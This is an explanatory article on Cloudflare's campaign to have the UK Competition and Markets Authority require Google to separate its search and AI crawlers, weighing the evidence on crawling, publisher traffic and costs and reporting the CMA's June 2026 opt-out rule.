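# Cloudflare's campaign to make Google separate its search and AI crawlers

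## Why could websites not refuse Google's AI without leaving Google Search?

Cloudflare is an American internet company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. It speeds up pages, protects against attacks and filters out unwanted automated traffic, and it says it handles traffic for about 20% of the web. Google's main crawler, a program called Googlebot that fetches web pages automatically, collects pages both for ordinary search results and for the AI-written answers that now appear alongside them. Since July 2025, Cloudflare and its co-founder and chief executive, Matthew Prince, have pressed Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that websites can allow the search crawler and block the AI one.

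Google Search gives AI answers through AI Overviews, which are summaries on the results page, and AI Mode, which handles longer and more complicated questions. Both take their material from web pages and link to some of them. A reader who finds the answer in the summary has less reason to click, and many sites depend on the advertising and subscription revenue that clicks bring. Google ran a randomised experiment and found that clicks to publishers' sites fell when an AI Overview appeared. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported the result in its January consultation document, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), but withheld the size of the fall as confidential. Google maintains that the remaining clicks are worth more because those visitors tend to spend longer on the site.

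### From a web page to an AI Overview

Google Search works in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article. Googlebot downloads the article's text, images and video from the newspaper's server. Google then analyses the copy and stores it in a database called the index. When somebody types a query, Google matches it against the index and returns the pages it ranks as most relevant.

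AI Overviews add steps to the serving stage. Google shows one only when its systems predict that a summary would add something to the ordinary results. It may then run several related searches on subtopics of the query, which it calls "query fan-out", and a language model uses the retrieved pages to write an answer. Supplying a model with pages retrieved at the time of the query is called grounding. Google describes grounding in more detail for outside developers who build on its Gemini models. In that description, the model determines whether a search would improve its response, generates the search queries, processes the results and returns an answer with its sources attached. AI Overviews may differ in the details, but they use the same idea.

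According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, a page can appear as a supporting link in an AI Overview if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show it in Search with a snippet, the line or two of text under a result's title. The newspaper's article doesn't have to meet any other technical requirements.

Grounding differs from training, in which a developer builds a model by adjusting its internal parameters using a very large body of text. The CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes* count fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as training. A site that withdraws a page from grounding can expect it to drop out of new answers once Google has registered the change, but withdrawing it from training helps only with later models. Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content it had already added to the models behind its AI search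 features, according to the regulator's final decision of June 2026, also titled *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google can use what Googlebot collects for indexing, grounding and developing models.

Websites have two ordinary ways to deal with an unwanted crawler. They can list it in robots.txt, a text file that states which crawlers may visit which parts of the site. Compliance is voluntary under the internet standard behind robots.txt. In a technical post of 1 July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) compared the file to a code-of-conduct sign at a community pool, which well-behaved visitors follow but which cannot stop anyone. Websites can also use a firewall, which checks each request as it arrives and can refuse to deliver the page. Cloudflare identifies crawlers by the name they declare (the "user agent") and by their internet addresses. To detect crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers,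 it looks for technical patterns in their traffic.

Google states that its common crawlers always follow robots.txt when they crawl automatically. But a website cannot tell from a Googlebot request what Google will do with the page, so its firewall can only allow or block the request for search and AI together.

### A news site's options in mid-2025

In June 2025, a news site that wanted readers from Google Search but did not want its reporting in AI Overviews could try three options described in Google's documentation.

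A website could block Googlebot, either at the firewall or with two lines in robots.txt. That would stop Google from fetching its articles for AI Overviews, but also for nearly all other uses. Google applies a site's instructions for Googlebot to all features of Search, to Google Images, Google Video and Google News, and to Discover, its feed of recommended articles. A "noindex" tag on individual pages has much the same result, since it removes them from both the search listings and the AI features.

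Few news businesses could afford to leave Google Search. The CMA found that Google Search, including Discover, supplied 37% of online referrals to 13 news and press publishers, more than all other third-party sources combined. One publisher projected internally that losing all its unpaid search traffic would cost about £5 million a year. Unsurprisingly, almost no website disallows Googlebot completely, according to Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*.

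A less drastic option was to disallow Google-Extended, a name that Google created for sites to list in robots.txt. This tells Google not to use the site's content to train future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and for Vertex AI, its service for business developers. It also keeps the site's pages out of some grounding outside Search. Google says that the setting affects neither inclusion nor ranking in Search, so using it should not reduce search traffic. But it does not keep content out of AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google treats those as part of Search and directs site owners to Google-Extended only for "some of Google's other systems". The CMA also found it unclear whether the setting reached every kind of AI-generated content that Google produces outside Search.

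Google-Extended is not a separate AI crawler, though press reports have often described it as one. Digiday's *Why Google must 'play by the same rules' as other AI companies*, an October 2025 interview with Prince, calls Googlebot the search crawler and Google-Extended the AI crawler, but adds that the two overlap in practice. The mistake dates back to when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. The headline of Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI* makes it too, although the article quotes Google's explanation that no such crawler exists. Cloudflare made the same mistake in its post of 1 July, which refers to "bots like Google-Extended".

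Google-Extended is a setting in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. Google fetches pages with its existing crawlers and checks the setting to decide what it may do with them. A site could block a separate AI crawler at the firewall, whether or not its operator cooperated. Google-Extended sends no requests to block, so the site hands over the page and relies on Google to honor the setting.

The remaining option was "nosnippet", a tag that a site places in a page's code, and it did work against AI Overviews. According to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, Google will not use a page with this tag as "a direct input for AI Overviews and AI Mode". The option was already available in mid-2025. PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, reported in March of that year that Google had added AI Mode to the tag's documentation. But the tag also removes the text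 snippet and any video preview from the page's ordinary search result, so readers must decide whether to click from a headline, a link and perhaps a small picture.

The best available estimate of how much traffic a site would lose by using the nosnippet tag is 45%, and it comes from Google. The company published it in February 2019 in a blog post arguing for changes to the European Union's copyright directive, so it had an interest in showing how much publishers gained from snippets. The research also predates AI answers in Search, and the CMA describes the display Google tested as only "broadly in line" with what nosnippet produces. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the tag would almost certainly reduce traffic, and the CMA thought it was likely to hurt a page's ranking as well.

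A site can use "max-snippet" to cap the snippet at a chosen number of characters, and "data-nosnippet" to exclude particular passages. A news site could have allowed 150 characters, enough for a sentence of description, and withheld the rest of the article. But the same cap limits what the AI features may take directly from the page, so the site could not show searchers a longer snippet while allowing the AI less text. The cap does not cover content that a publisher supplies as structured data (machine-readable labels that many sites add to help search engines) or licenses to Google separately.

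Google can read a nosnippet tag only if Googlebot fetches the page, so the tag has no effect if the site owner also blocks Googlebot. A change to these tags takes effect only after Google crawls and processes the page again, which Google estimates can take from several days to several months. By then, most of a news article's readers may already have visited the page.

The CMA concluded in January 2026 that these controls did not give publishers enough choice. In the summer of 2025, Google had no specific opt-out for AI features in Search. Google said in January 2026, in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, that it was exploring one, and it began testing one that June.

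### How the campaign began

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers "by default" unless they had permission. The policy was milder than that phrase suggests. Cloudflare (2025) said in its press release that it would ask the owner of every new domain at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers. Existing customers already had a one-click block, which more than a million of them had switched on. Condé Nast, the Associated Press, Reddit and dozens of other companies and organisations backed the change. Cloudflare also opened a private trial of "pay per crawl", which lets publishers set fees for AI companies that want access to their sites, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

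Cloudflare's justification was that AI firms took pages and sent few readers back. It compared the pages each firm's crawlers fetched in June 2025 with the visits that came from that firm's services. Google crawled about 14 pages for every visit it sent, OpenAI about 1,700 and Anthropic about 73,000. Cloudflare called these its best estimates and warned that they could miss visits from mobile apps, which do not always disclose where a visitor came from. On these figures, site owners had a strong reason to block OpenAI and Anthropic but would hesitate to block Google, because it sent them far more readers for each page it took.

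Cloudflare had only a partial answer for Google. It offered to manage customers' robots.txt files and add the Google-Extended line for them. Many sites could use the help, since only about 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains had a robots.txt file, and just 5.6% of those files mentioned Google-Extended. But these changes could not keep a site out of AI Overviews, as search marketers immediately noticed.

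Prince replied on the social network X on 3 July that Gemini was blocked by default. He added that Cloudflare would also get Google to let sites refuse the Answer Box and AI Overviews while staying in the ordinary search index. (The Answer Box is the short extract that Google sometimes shows above its results.) Site owners had been asking Google for this option without success. *We Will Get Google To Provide A Way To Block AI Overviews* (2025), an article on the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, questioned the basis for Prince's confidence.

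Prince gave two reasons, which PPC Land (2025) collected. He was "encouraged" by conversations with Google, and if those failed, Cloudflare would "pass a law somewhere that requires them to break out their crawlers". He said this "wouldn't be hard" because legislators in many jurisdictions stood ready to act, but he didn't name the legislators or the jurisdictions.

Google had not responded to requests for comment on Prince's claims when PPC Land published its report, so the only evidence that talks were promising in July 2025 is Prince's word. In October, after a trip to London to put his case to the CMA, he told Digiday he was still "hopeful" that Google would act voluntarily, but he thought regulatory pressure had made that harder because Google was waiting for the regulators to move. If Google refused, he saw "plenty of levers that we can pull to force them".

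### What Cloudflare stood to gain

Having customers on both sides does not make Cloudflare neutral about the outcome, although Prince said in the same interview that the company "doesn't have a dog in the fight". Publishers use its network for security and access control, and AI companies use it to deliver their services.

Cloudflare has a business interest in separate crawlers, not just in more choice for publishers. It sells tools that manage bots and is building a market in which AI companies pay to crawl. Both depend on telling AI crawlers from search crawlers when a request arrives. If Google used a separate AI crawler, Cloudflare's customers could block it with Cloudflare's firewall or charge Google through pay per crawl. If Google instead offered its own setting, publishers might get the protection they wanted without Cloudflare's involvement in enforcing it.

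Prince told Digiday that other AI companies were willing to pay for content, but not while Google got the same content for nothing. If he is right, Google's free access holds back the market that Cloudflare hopes to run. Google's own documentation still supports the central part of his description of the problem, that in mid-2025 a news site could not keep its full search listing and stay out of AI Overviews. But his preferred remedy needs a separate justification, because a well-designed opt-out run by Google might solve the publishers' problem without solving Cloudflare's.

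## What did Cloudflare tell the UK regulator, and does its evidence support it?

The UK already had a law suited to Cloudflare's aim when Prince said in July 2025 that the company might "pass a law somewhere". The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA write binding rules, called conduct requirements, for a single company without proving that it broke competition law. The CMA must first designate the company as having strategic market status (SMS), meaning it has large, lasting power and a strategically important position in a digital activity.

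The regime came into force on 1 January 2025, and the CMA opened an investigation into Google's search services two weeks later. It considered publishers' complaints from early on. The CMA's case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, shows that it met publishers that January. In June it published a list of possible measures, including more transparency and control for publishers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority closes consultation on its proposed decision*.

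On 10 October 2025 the CMA (2025) designated Google, which handles more than 90% of UK searches. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, whose position the CMA said it would keep under review. Designating Google allowed the CMA to propose rules, but it was not a finding of wrongdoing and did not require Google to change anything.

Cloudflare's CEO, Matthew Prince, went to London in October 2025 to urge the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to make Google separate its search and AI crawlers. Sarah Perez (2025) reported the visit on 21 October in *Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince is pushing UK regulator to unbundle Google's search*. Prince told Digiday afterwards that the CMA's staff had impressed him with their rigour, and described the change he wanted as "super modest". He also warned that blocking Google's crawler could disrupt a site's advertising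 systems, according to Digital Watch's *Cloudflare calls for UK action on Google's AI crawlers*. Cloudflare's later written case relied on lost search traffic instead.

The CMA published its draft rules on 28 January 2026. Its *Consultation* (2026) proposed requiring Google to offer controls that let publishers keep content crawled for search out of its AI features and services. The CMA had also considered requiring separate crawlers, which it thought could be equally effective but would cost Google and websites more. Its proportionality test requires it to choose the least onerous of equally effective measures, so Cloudflare had to show that separation would work better than Google's controls or would not cost more. Cloudflare argued both, first in a blog post the week the draft rules were published and then in a formal submission, Cloudflare (2026), on 25 February.

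### The case for separate crawlers

The CMA had already accepted that websites cannot realistically block Googlebot. Cloudflare argued that this distorts competition between AI companies. If a site can block an AI company's crawler, the company has a reason to negotiate for access. Google has little reason to do so because it already gets the pages through search, and rivals then hesitate to pay too, as Prince had already complained.

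The CMA agreed that Google could obtain content for AI answers in a way its competitors could not match. But Prince overstated the difference between them when he told Digiday that Google's position was "we're never going to pay". The CMA noted that Google had already made some content deals, including one with Reddit to use its material in AI models.

Cloudflare disagreed with the CMA mainly over the remedy. Under an opt-out control, Googlebot would still collect the page, and the publisher would rely on Google to honour its choice. Google would also design the control, decide much of its scope and supply the data on how it worked. With separate crawlers, a site could allow the search crawler and block the AI crawler at its own firewall. Its server logs would show which crawler had visited and what it had fetched. Cloudflare named its own Crawl Control as one tool publishers could use for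 this, so the remedy would also have helped Cloudflare's business.

Cloudflare called the change "technically straightforward". It said Google would mainly have to declare the purpose of each request by using different user agents, such as "Googlebot-search" and "Googlebot-train". Google would not have to revise its existing models, because the rule would apply only to future training and grounding. Cloudflare also noted that Google already runs nearly 20 other crawlers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic use separate bots for different purposes. It expected no increase in the load on websites, and possibly a decrease if many blocked the AI crawler.

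The comparison with OpenAI supports only part of this case. According to Cloudflare's annual report, *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (2025), OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training material, OAI-SearchBot to find sites for ChatGPT's search features, and ChatGPT-User to visit pages when a user asks a question. So an AI company can use separate crawlers for training and search. But publishers wanted Google to separate ordinary search results from AI answers. OpenAI's crawlers are not a precedent for that, because ChatGPT's search is itself an AI service and OpenAI has no large conventional search engine.

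Cloudflare's suggested names leave the same gap. "Googlebot-train" would cover training, whereas AI Overviews depend on grounding. Cloudflare did ask for a separate grounding category, but AI Overviews draw on pages already in Google's search index. A site that blocked a grounding crawler would still give its pages to the search crawler, so the block would keep them out of AI Overviews only if Google also stopped its AI features from reading the index.

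The CMA made a similar point in January, when it said that separation would need additional rules to stop Google from recombining data from the different crawlers. Separate crawlers would therefore give publishers a better record of Google's visits and a way to refuse any visit made only for AI, but publishers still could not see what Google did with the copy it collected for search, which is the copy that matters most for AI Overviews.

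Google's other crawlers are also weak evidence of what it would cost to split Googlebot. One, for example, checks pages that carry Google's ads, and another retrieves images embedded in emails. Googlebot is far larger. In 2025, it accounted for more than a quarter of the traffic from bots that Cloudflare had verified.

### Does Google see more of the web because sites can't block it?

Cloudflare supported its competition argument with a count of the unique URLs (page addresses) that each crawler successfully fetched from sites on its network between 1 December 2025 and 31 January 2026. Googlebot reached about 8% of the URLs in Cloudflare's sample. In a similar Cloudflare count for October and November, Googlebot reached 11.6% of pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*. The table shows how many times more pages Googlebot reached than five other crawlers. The October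 and November multiples are Googlebot's share divided by each other crawler's share.

| Crawler | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 4.8 | 1.70 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 3.2 | 1.76 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent (Meta) | 4.8 | 2.99 |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 4.5 | 3.26 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | nearly 200 | 167 |

Cloudflare presented the winter figures as evidence of Google's "privileged access". But the number of pages a crawler reaches depends on how many pages its operator tries to fetch as well as how many sites block it. In Cloudflare's longer list, Googlebot reached about 1,800 times as many URLs as archive.org_bot, the Internet Archive's crawler, and blocking can hardly explain a gap of that size. A better test would compare how many pages each crawler requested with how many of those requests sites refused, but Cloudflare did not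 include those numbers.

Bingbot fits Cloudflare's interpretation least well. Microsoft uses it for both search and AI, and few sites block it completely. If Googlebot reached more pages mainly because sites rarely block it, Bingbot should also have reached more pages than the AI crawlers that sites often block. But in the winter count it reached only a little over half as many as GPTBot or ClaudeBot. Microsoft evidently chose to crawl less, and Google's choice to crawl more must explain at least some of Googlebot's lead.

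The lead also changed too quickly for blocking to be a likely explanation. Googlebot's advantage over ClaudeBot fell from 4.8 times to 1.7 times between the two counts, although websites depended on Google Search just as much in January as in October. Either Cloudflare's samples differed or the companies changed how much they crawled. Large changes in crawling are common. Cloudflare described GPTBot's activity in 2025 as "quite volatile" and found that ClaudeBot's crawling doubled in the first half of the year before declining. The size of Google's lead also depends on which count is used. The headline of PPC Land's *Cloudflare CEO*, an article about the winter data, put Google's lead over OpenAI at three times, which fits the autumn count but not the winter one.

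Comparing Googlebot with GPTBot is also uneven, because Googlebot's total covers search as well as AI while GPTBot's covers only training. The CMA found, from outside data for November 2024 and July 2025, that Googlebot's activity was broadly in line with its level before Google introduced AI Overviews at scale. This is consistent with Cloudflare's complaint that Google reuses its search crawl for AI. But it means most of Googlebot's lead probably comes from Google running a very large search engine, so the multiples do not measure how much Google gains in AI from sites' inability to refuse it.

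Cloudflare's own products may also have affected the count. The count included only successful fetches, and many customers had already turned on Cloudflare's block against AI crawlers. That probably lowered the totals for GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and their gap with Googlebot may be smaller on the rest of the web. Even with those blocks, both crawlers reached more than half as many pages as Googlebot, so their operators were at a disadvantage but not shut out.

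Cloudflare's data on blocking are more direct evidence of whether sites feel free to refuse Google. Among websites using its AI crawler controls between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many blocked other popular AI crawlers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot, as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. These customers had chosen a tool for managing AI crawlers, so they may not be typical. But the robots.txt files of the 10,000 most popular domains show the same pattern. The crawlers most often excluded from entire sites were GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, while restrictions on Googlebot and Bingbot usually covered only certain sections, probably ones such as login pages.

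Fear of losing Google traffic is a good but probably incomplete explanation for this pattern. Sites also leave Bingbot unblocked, even though Bing supplied only 3.1% of the search referrals Cloudflare measured in 2025, against nearly 90% for Google. They also block Google-Extended less often than GPTBot, according to a Google document cited by the CMA, although Google says blocking Google-Extended doesn't affect search ranking. A few publishers told the CMA they had left it alone partly because they were unsure how it worked. So some of the gap reflects goodwill towards search engines in general and confusion about Google's settings. The blocking data still support Cloudflare's claim that sites depend on Googlebot, and are stronger evidence for it than Cloudflare's page counts are for its claim about Google's advantage in AI.

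### Do AI features send readers to websites?

In its January post, Cloudflare claimed that AI Overviews and AI Mode return "very little, if any, traffic" to websites. Its own comparison of pages crawled with visits received cannot test this, because it counts all visits from Google together, whether they came from an AI Overview or an ordinary result.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, provides independent evidence. Its *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, analysed 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. According to figures quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, people who visited a results page with an AI summary clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits and a link inside the summary on 1%. On results pages without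 a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

Google objected to the study's "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reported. The objection is partly reasonable, because Pew compared different searches. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need only a short answer, where people would click less anyway, so the 7-point difference may overstate the effect of the summaries. Google's own randomised experiment avoids this problem by comparing clicks with and without an AI Overview on searches that would have triggered one. It also found fewer clicks with AI Overviews.

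Together, the two studies make it very likely that AI Overviews reduce visits to websites. "Very little" fairly describes the traffic from links inside the summaries in Pew's data, but "if any" goes too far. According to the CMA, which redacted the rates themselves, Google's figures show that the click-through rate on those links more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025. AI Overviews appeared on a minority of UK searches in June 2025, so their effect on a site's total search traffic was smaller than their effect on the searches where they appeared. Pew's study did not cover AI Mode.

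Lost clicks are a reason to give publishers a choice, but a publisher that opts out may not get those clicks back. If one newspaper withdraws its article, Google can often write the summary from other pages, and the reader may still read no further than the summary. The CMA acknowledged that Google's index was large enough to provide many substitutes. This limits what either remedy could do for a single site, since neither blocking a separate AI crawler nor using an opt-out control would remove the summary from the results page. Publishers would have more influence if many withdrew together, or if their material were hard for Google to replace.

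### What Cloudflare asked for if the CMA refused

Cloudflare also told the CMA how to strengthen the draft rules if the regulator rejected separation. It wanted a single set of controls, for whole sites and for individual pages, that would cover Google's AI both inside and outside Search. The CMA had already proposed page-level control inside Search, but for AI outside Search it planned to rely on Google-Extended, a single setting that covers both training and grounding.

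Cloudflare asked for publishers to be given separate choices over search indexing, training and fine-tuning, and grounding or summarisation. It reasoned that training and grounding offer publishers different things in return. A publisher might demand a licence fee for training but allow grounding for free if the citations reliably sent it interested readers. Above all, Cloudflare wanted publishers to be able to allow only indexing without losing search ranking.

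The CMA's January draft did not let publishers opt out of having their content used to fine-tune the models behind AI features in Search. Google had argued that such an opt-out could cause its systems to rank a publisher's pages lower or incorrectly. Cloudflare replied that Google should, if necessary, maintain separate models for ranking and for AI answers, even if that meant duplicating them. The CMA added the fine-tuning opt-out to its final rules in June.

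Cloudflare also wanted Google to give publishers more information. Google would have to notify them when it changed a control or extended it to a new AI service, so they would not have to keep checking its documentation. It would also have to report clicks and impressions (the number of times a page appeared) separately for each AI feature, so publishers could compare traffic from AI Overviews and AI Mode before deciding whether to stay in them.

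For enforcement, Cloudflare proposed regular audits by an independent third party. These would include random on-site inspections and adversarial testing, in which auditors would try to find cases where Google's controls failed. The audits would check that Google honoured opt-outs and did not penalise the sites that used them. Cloudflare's preferred remedy would have required much the same checks, because firewalls cannot monitor how Google uses pages collected for search.

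Cloudflare thought controls designed largely by Google would "very likely" fail. It therefore asked the CMA to commit, in the text of the rule, to moving quickly to stronger measures, such as mandatory crawler separation, if Google did not comply or the controls did not work.

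## How did Google answer, and why did the regulator not order separate crawlers?

Google opposed crawler separation throughout the CMA's consultation but gradually accepted the idea of an opt-out. On 28 January 2026, the day the CMA published its draft rules, Google said it was "exploring" controls that would let sites refuse AI features in Search. It wanted these controls to be simple for site owners and to avoid "breaking Search" by giving users a fragmented or confusing experience. By 18 March, Google (2026) said it was "developing" the controls.

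Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), dated 25 February, sets out its detailed objections. Google thought it could meet the core of the draft, which was a new control over grounding in Search and a clearer description of Google-Extended. But it called crawler separation "an extreme structural remedy". It argued that splitting the crawler would disrupt Search and take engineers away from new features, and could double the crawling load on sites that wanted to appear in AI answers. It saw no tangible benefit to consumers and no improvement on the control the CMA had already proposed.

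Google also disputed that AI features were to blame for publishers' lost traffic. It said the CMA's 37% figure for Google's share of news publishers' referrals came from too narrow a sample, and that visits to news sites had been falling for over a decade as readers moved to social media. AI Overviews did not reach the UK until September 2024, but in a 2016 European Commission survey, 47% of UK users who browsed news through search engines, social media or aggregators did not click through to the articles.

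The long decline has other causes, but AI Overviews could still have made it worse, as Google's own experiment suggests. The CMA did not investigate the 37% figure further. It thought the benefits it had left out of its calculations would outweigh any overestimate.

### Fine-tuning, single pages and outside audits

Google wanted the final rule to exempt fine-tuning, as the January draft had. It repeated its warning that opting out could hurt a publisher's ranking, because the same models also help rank pages. It also said that fine-tuning had little to do with the complaint that AI answers replace visits to websites.

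Publishers replied that the exemption left a loophole, because Google could fine-tune a model on articles it could no longer use for grounding. The CMA agreed. Google then told the CMA that it could keep withheld content out of future fine-tuning for models used only to write AI answers in Search, and that it did not expect to need an additional control. This makes its earlier objection look overstated. Google's assurance did not cover models that both rank pages and write answers, but the CMA's final rule covers any model that writes the answers.

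Google also resisted page-level controls. It said that if publishers switched pages in and out, it would have to keep re-crawling them, which would raise costs for both sides. The CMA had seen no evidence of this and noted that Google already offered comparable controls over individual pages. The Guardian's owner and the News Media Association, a trade body, suggested that Google could simply add another tag. Google eventually accepted that page-level control was feasible but asked for nine months to build it, and the CMA agreed.

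Google had more success opposing outside audits. In January, the CMA had proposed an initial audit by an independent third party, who would try, among other things, to make opted-out content appear in AI answers. Google objected that the CMA had never found a technical failure in Google's controls, and said publishers could test them by entering prompts about their own articles.

A publisher's own tests would be a poor substitute for an audit. Google says in the same response that its AI answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so an article's absence from a few answers does not prove that the control works. A publisher also cannot tell from an answer whether Google used its article for training. The CMA nevertheless dropped the initial audit because it decided that Google's implementation plan and regular compliance reports made the audit unnecessary.

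### Would separate crawlers have worked better?

Many publishers agreed with Cloudflare that separation would be more effective than controls run by Google. They included the BBC, the Guardian's owner, DMG Media (which publishes the *Daily Mail*), the European Publishers Council and the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body. They argued that an opt-out would give publishers less usable data on crawling, and less confidence that Google was respecting their choices, than separate crawlers would. Some also wanted separate crawlers so they could use other companies' tools and marketplaces to control access and sell licences.

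This view had some academic support. In the University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google's web search dominance could address a "fundamental asymmetry"*, researchers in digital markets regulation broadly backed the CMA's approach but warned that the opt-out might not be workable and that Google might have to separate its crawlers.

The CMA was not convinced that Google needed to separate its crawlers. It told roundtable participants that separate crawlers and a publisher control would both need monitoring before publishers could trust them, according to its *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*. In its June decision, the CMA judged the two remedies "comparably effective". It accepted that separate crawlers could give publishers more data on why Google was fetching their pages, but did not think publishers needed that data to decide whether to opt out. It also accepted that other companies'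 tools could help, but thought a well-designed control would be enough.

The CMA was right about monitoring, because blocking a second crawler would not affect the copy that Google collects for search. Cloudflare and the European Publishers Council acknowledged that well-developed controls could still help publishers.

The finding also depended on how the CMA had defined its aim, which was to give publishers "sufficient" control, transparency and trust to make informed decisions. Once the CMA judged the opt-out sufficient, any further advantages of separate crawlers did not affect the comparison. Fairer competition between Google and other AI companies, which was central to Cloudflare's case, was an expected benefit of the rule but not part of this aim.

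The CMA weakened its position by dropping the independent audit. In January it had seen "intrinsic value" in one because publishers did not trust Google to apply its controls as described. By June it had removed the audit but still considered the opt-out as effective as separate crawlers, which would at least have let publishers see some of Google's activity for themselves.

### What would separation have cost?

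The CMA considered the remedies equally effective, so it had to choose the less onerous one. Its January consultation document contains most of the cost analysis, although the published version omits or blurs several of Google's figures.

| Cost of separation | Estimate by | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running a separate crawler and index | Google | Over £150 million a year (exact figure withheld) |
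| Retraining AI models | Google | Hundreds of millions of dollars (details withheld) |
| Diverting staff from other AI work | Google | A figure in billions of pounds a year (withheld) |
| Costs to websites, hosts and delivery networks, including effects on innovation | Google | Hundreds of millions a year (exact figure withheld) |
| Extra data sent by websites | CMA | At least £25 million to £50 million a year |
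| Extra electricity used by Google | CMA | £30 million to £45 million a year |

Google warned that its estimates were "directional only" because such costs are hard to forecast. The CMA acknowledged this but gave weight to the estimates' "broad magnitudes". It did not examine the retraining and staffing costs in detail because it thought the direct costs were enough to decide the matter.

The CMA also made two rough calculations. For data transfer, it assumed that a separate AI crawler would add about 30% to Google's crawling, because that was roughly the scale of OpenAI's crawlers relative to Googlebot in July 2025, according to Cloudflare's data. Fetching 30% of Google's 100-million-gigabyte index every month, at $0.12 a gigabyte, would cost websites about $43 million a year. After converting this to pounds, leaving out the first year and discounting later ones, the CMA got an average of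 about £25 million a year over five years. Doubling the amount of data gave the higher figure of £50 million.

The price per gigabyte was what Google Cloud charged to send small volumes of data from Europe to North America, and large sites probably pay less. Even at that price, the cost is a tiny fraction of a penny for each of the hundreds of billions of pages in Google's index. That fits the view of DMG Media and the Guardian's owner that separation would not materially increase the load on their servers. The CMA replied that small costs per publisher add up to a large total.

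The electricity estimate is less reliable. The CMA took the energy use of Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, and scaled it up to allow for Google's much larger crawl and the images and code Google also collects. It called the method "highly illustrative".

By contrast, the CMA expected an opt-out to work largely within Google's existing systems, which already let sites control how Search uses individual pages. Google told the regulator that building the opt-out would involve "massive complexity" but would cost less than separation. The published document leaves out how long Google said the work would take. Google had been evaluating more detailed controls since at least April 2024, according to an internal document that the US Department of Justice published.

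Several publishers doubted Google's figures, partly because the company already runs many crawlers. The CMA answered that Google's other crawlers were too small to be a useful comparison. Googlebot made about 50% of web crawls in May 2025, Google's image crawler 3.3% and its remaining crawlers 4.3%. These shares come from a blog post by Thunderbit, a software vendor, so they are only a rough guide.

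The European Publishers Council and the Guardian's owner said separating the crawlers would not be too burdensome, and the News/Media Alliance called it the most proportionate option. Microsoft and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, considered it disproportionate. Microsoft had reason to be wary of a precedent because its Bingbot also collects pages for both search and AI.

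The CMA relied heavily on Google for how much more separate crawlers would cost than an opt-out, but less for its conclusion that an opt-out would be cheaper. The CMA's own two estimates of the cost of separate crawlers add up to between £55 million and £95 million a year, excluding the cost of building a new crawler. These estimates are independent of Google's total, but both rest on the same assumption as that total, that a second crawler would have to fetch many pages again.

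Some publishers challenged that assumption. Google would have to label its requests by purpose, as Cloudflare had proposed, and stop its AI features from using pages collected for search. It could build a separate AI index, as its estimate assumed, or keep one index and restrict what its AI features could read. The second approach would probably be much cheaper, but it would work much like an opt-out.

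Google could probably have afforded to separate its crawlers. UK firms spent more than £10 billion on Google search advertising in a year, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), so a cost of £150 million would be about 1.5% of that. But under the CMA's test, affordability did not matter if a cheaper remedy was equally effective. Publishers therefore had more to gain by challenging the finding on effectiveness than by disputing the exact cost. If the CMA had found separation more effective, it would have had to weigh the extra benefits against the extra cost.

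### What did the CMA order instead?

The CMA imposed the Publisher Conduct Requirement on 3 June 2026. The *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the binding text. It requires Google to let publishers stop content collected for Search from being used for training and grounding, both inside and outside Search. The requirement covers AI answers shown to people in the UK, but publishers anywhere can use the controls.

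Google must also explain how it uses publishers' content and take reasonable steps to credit it clearly and accurately in AI answers, with a clear way for users to reach the source. It must tell publishers how often their content appears in its AI search features and how often users click on it. Publishers must be able to identify visits from those features so that they can judge Google's claim that these visitors are more valuable.

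Cloudflare got several of the changes it had requested in case the CMA refused separation, but few of the outside checks.

| Cloudflare's request | The CMA's decision |
|---|---|
| Control over fine-tuning | Included, but Google can leave content already in its models |
| Control over individual pages for all Google AI | Required only for grounding in Search |
| Separate choices for training and grounding | Available in Search; one setting covers both elsewhere |
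| No loss of search ranking | Google may not penalise sites for opting out |
| Notice when controls change | Google must keep its public explanation up to date |
| Separate data for each AI feature | Rejected in favour of combined figures |
| Regular independent audits | Not required, but the CMA can commission an outside report |
| A commitment to stronger measures if controls fail | No commitment to separation, but a duty to keep the rule under review |

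Publishers cannot fully separate training from grounding. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects Google to use Google-Extended as the training control for AI Overviews and AI Mode. That setting also withdraws content from grounding in the Gemini assistant. A newspaper that refuses training can therefore still appear in AI Overviews, but it cannot let Gemini use and link to its articles. Google had argued that separate settings would be "a free-rider's charter", because publishers could accept traffic from AI answers while refusing to help build the models. The CMA saw no evidence that its aims required a further split.

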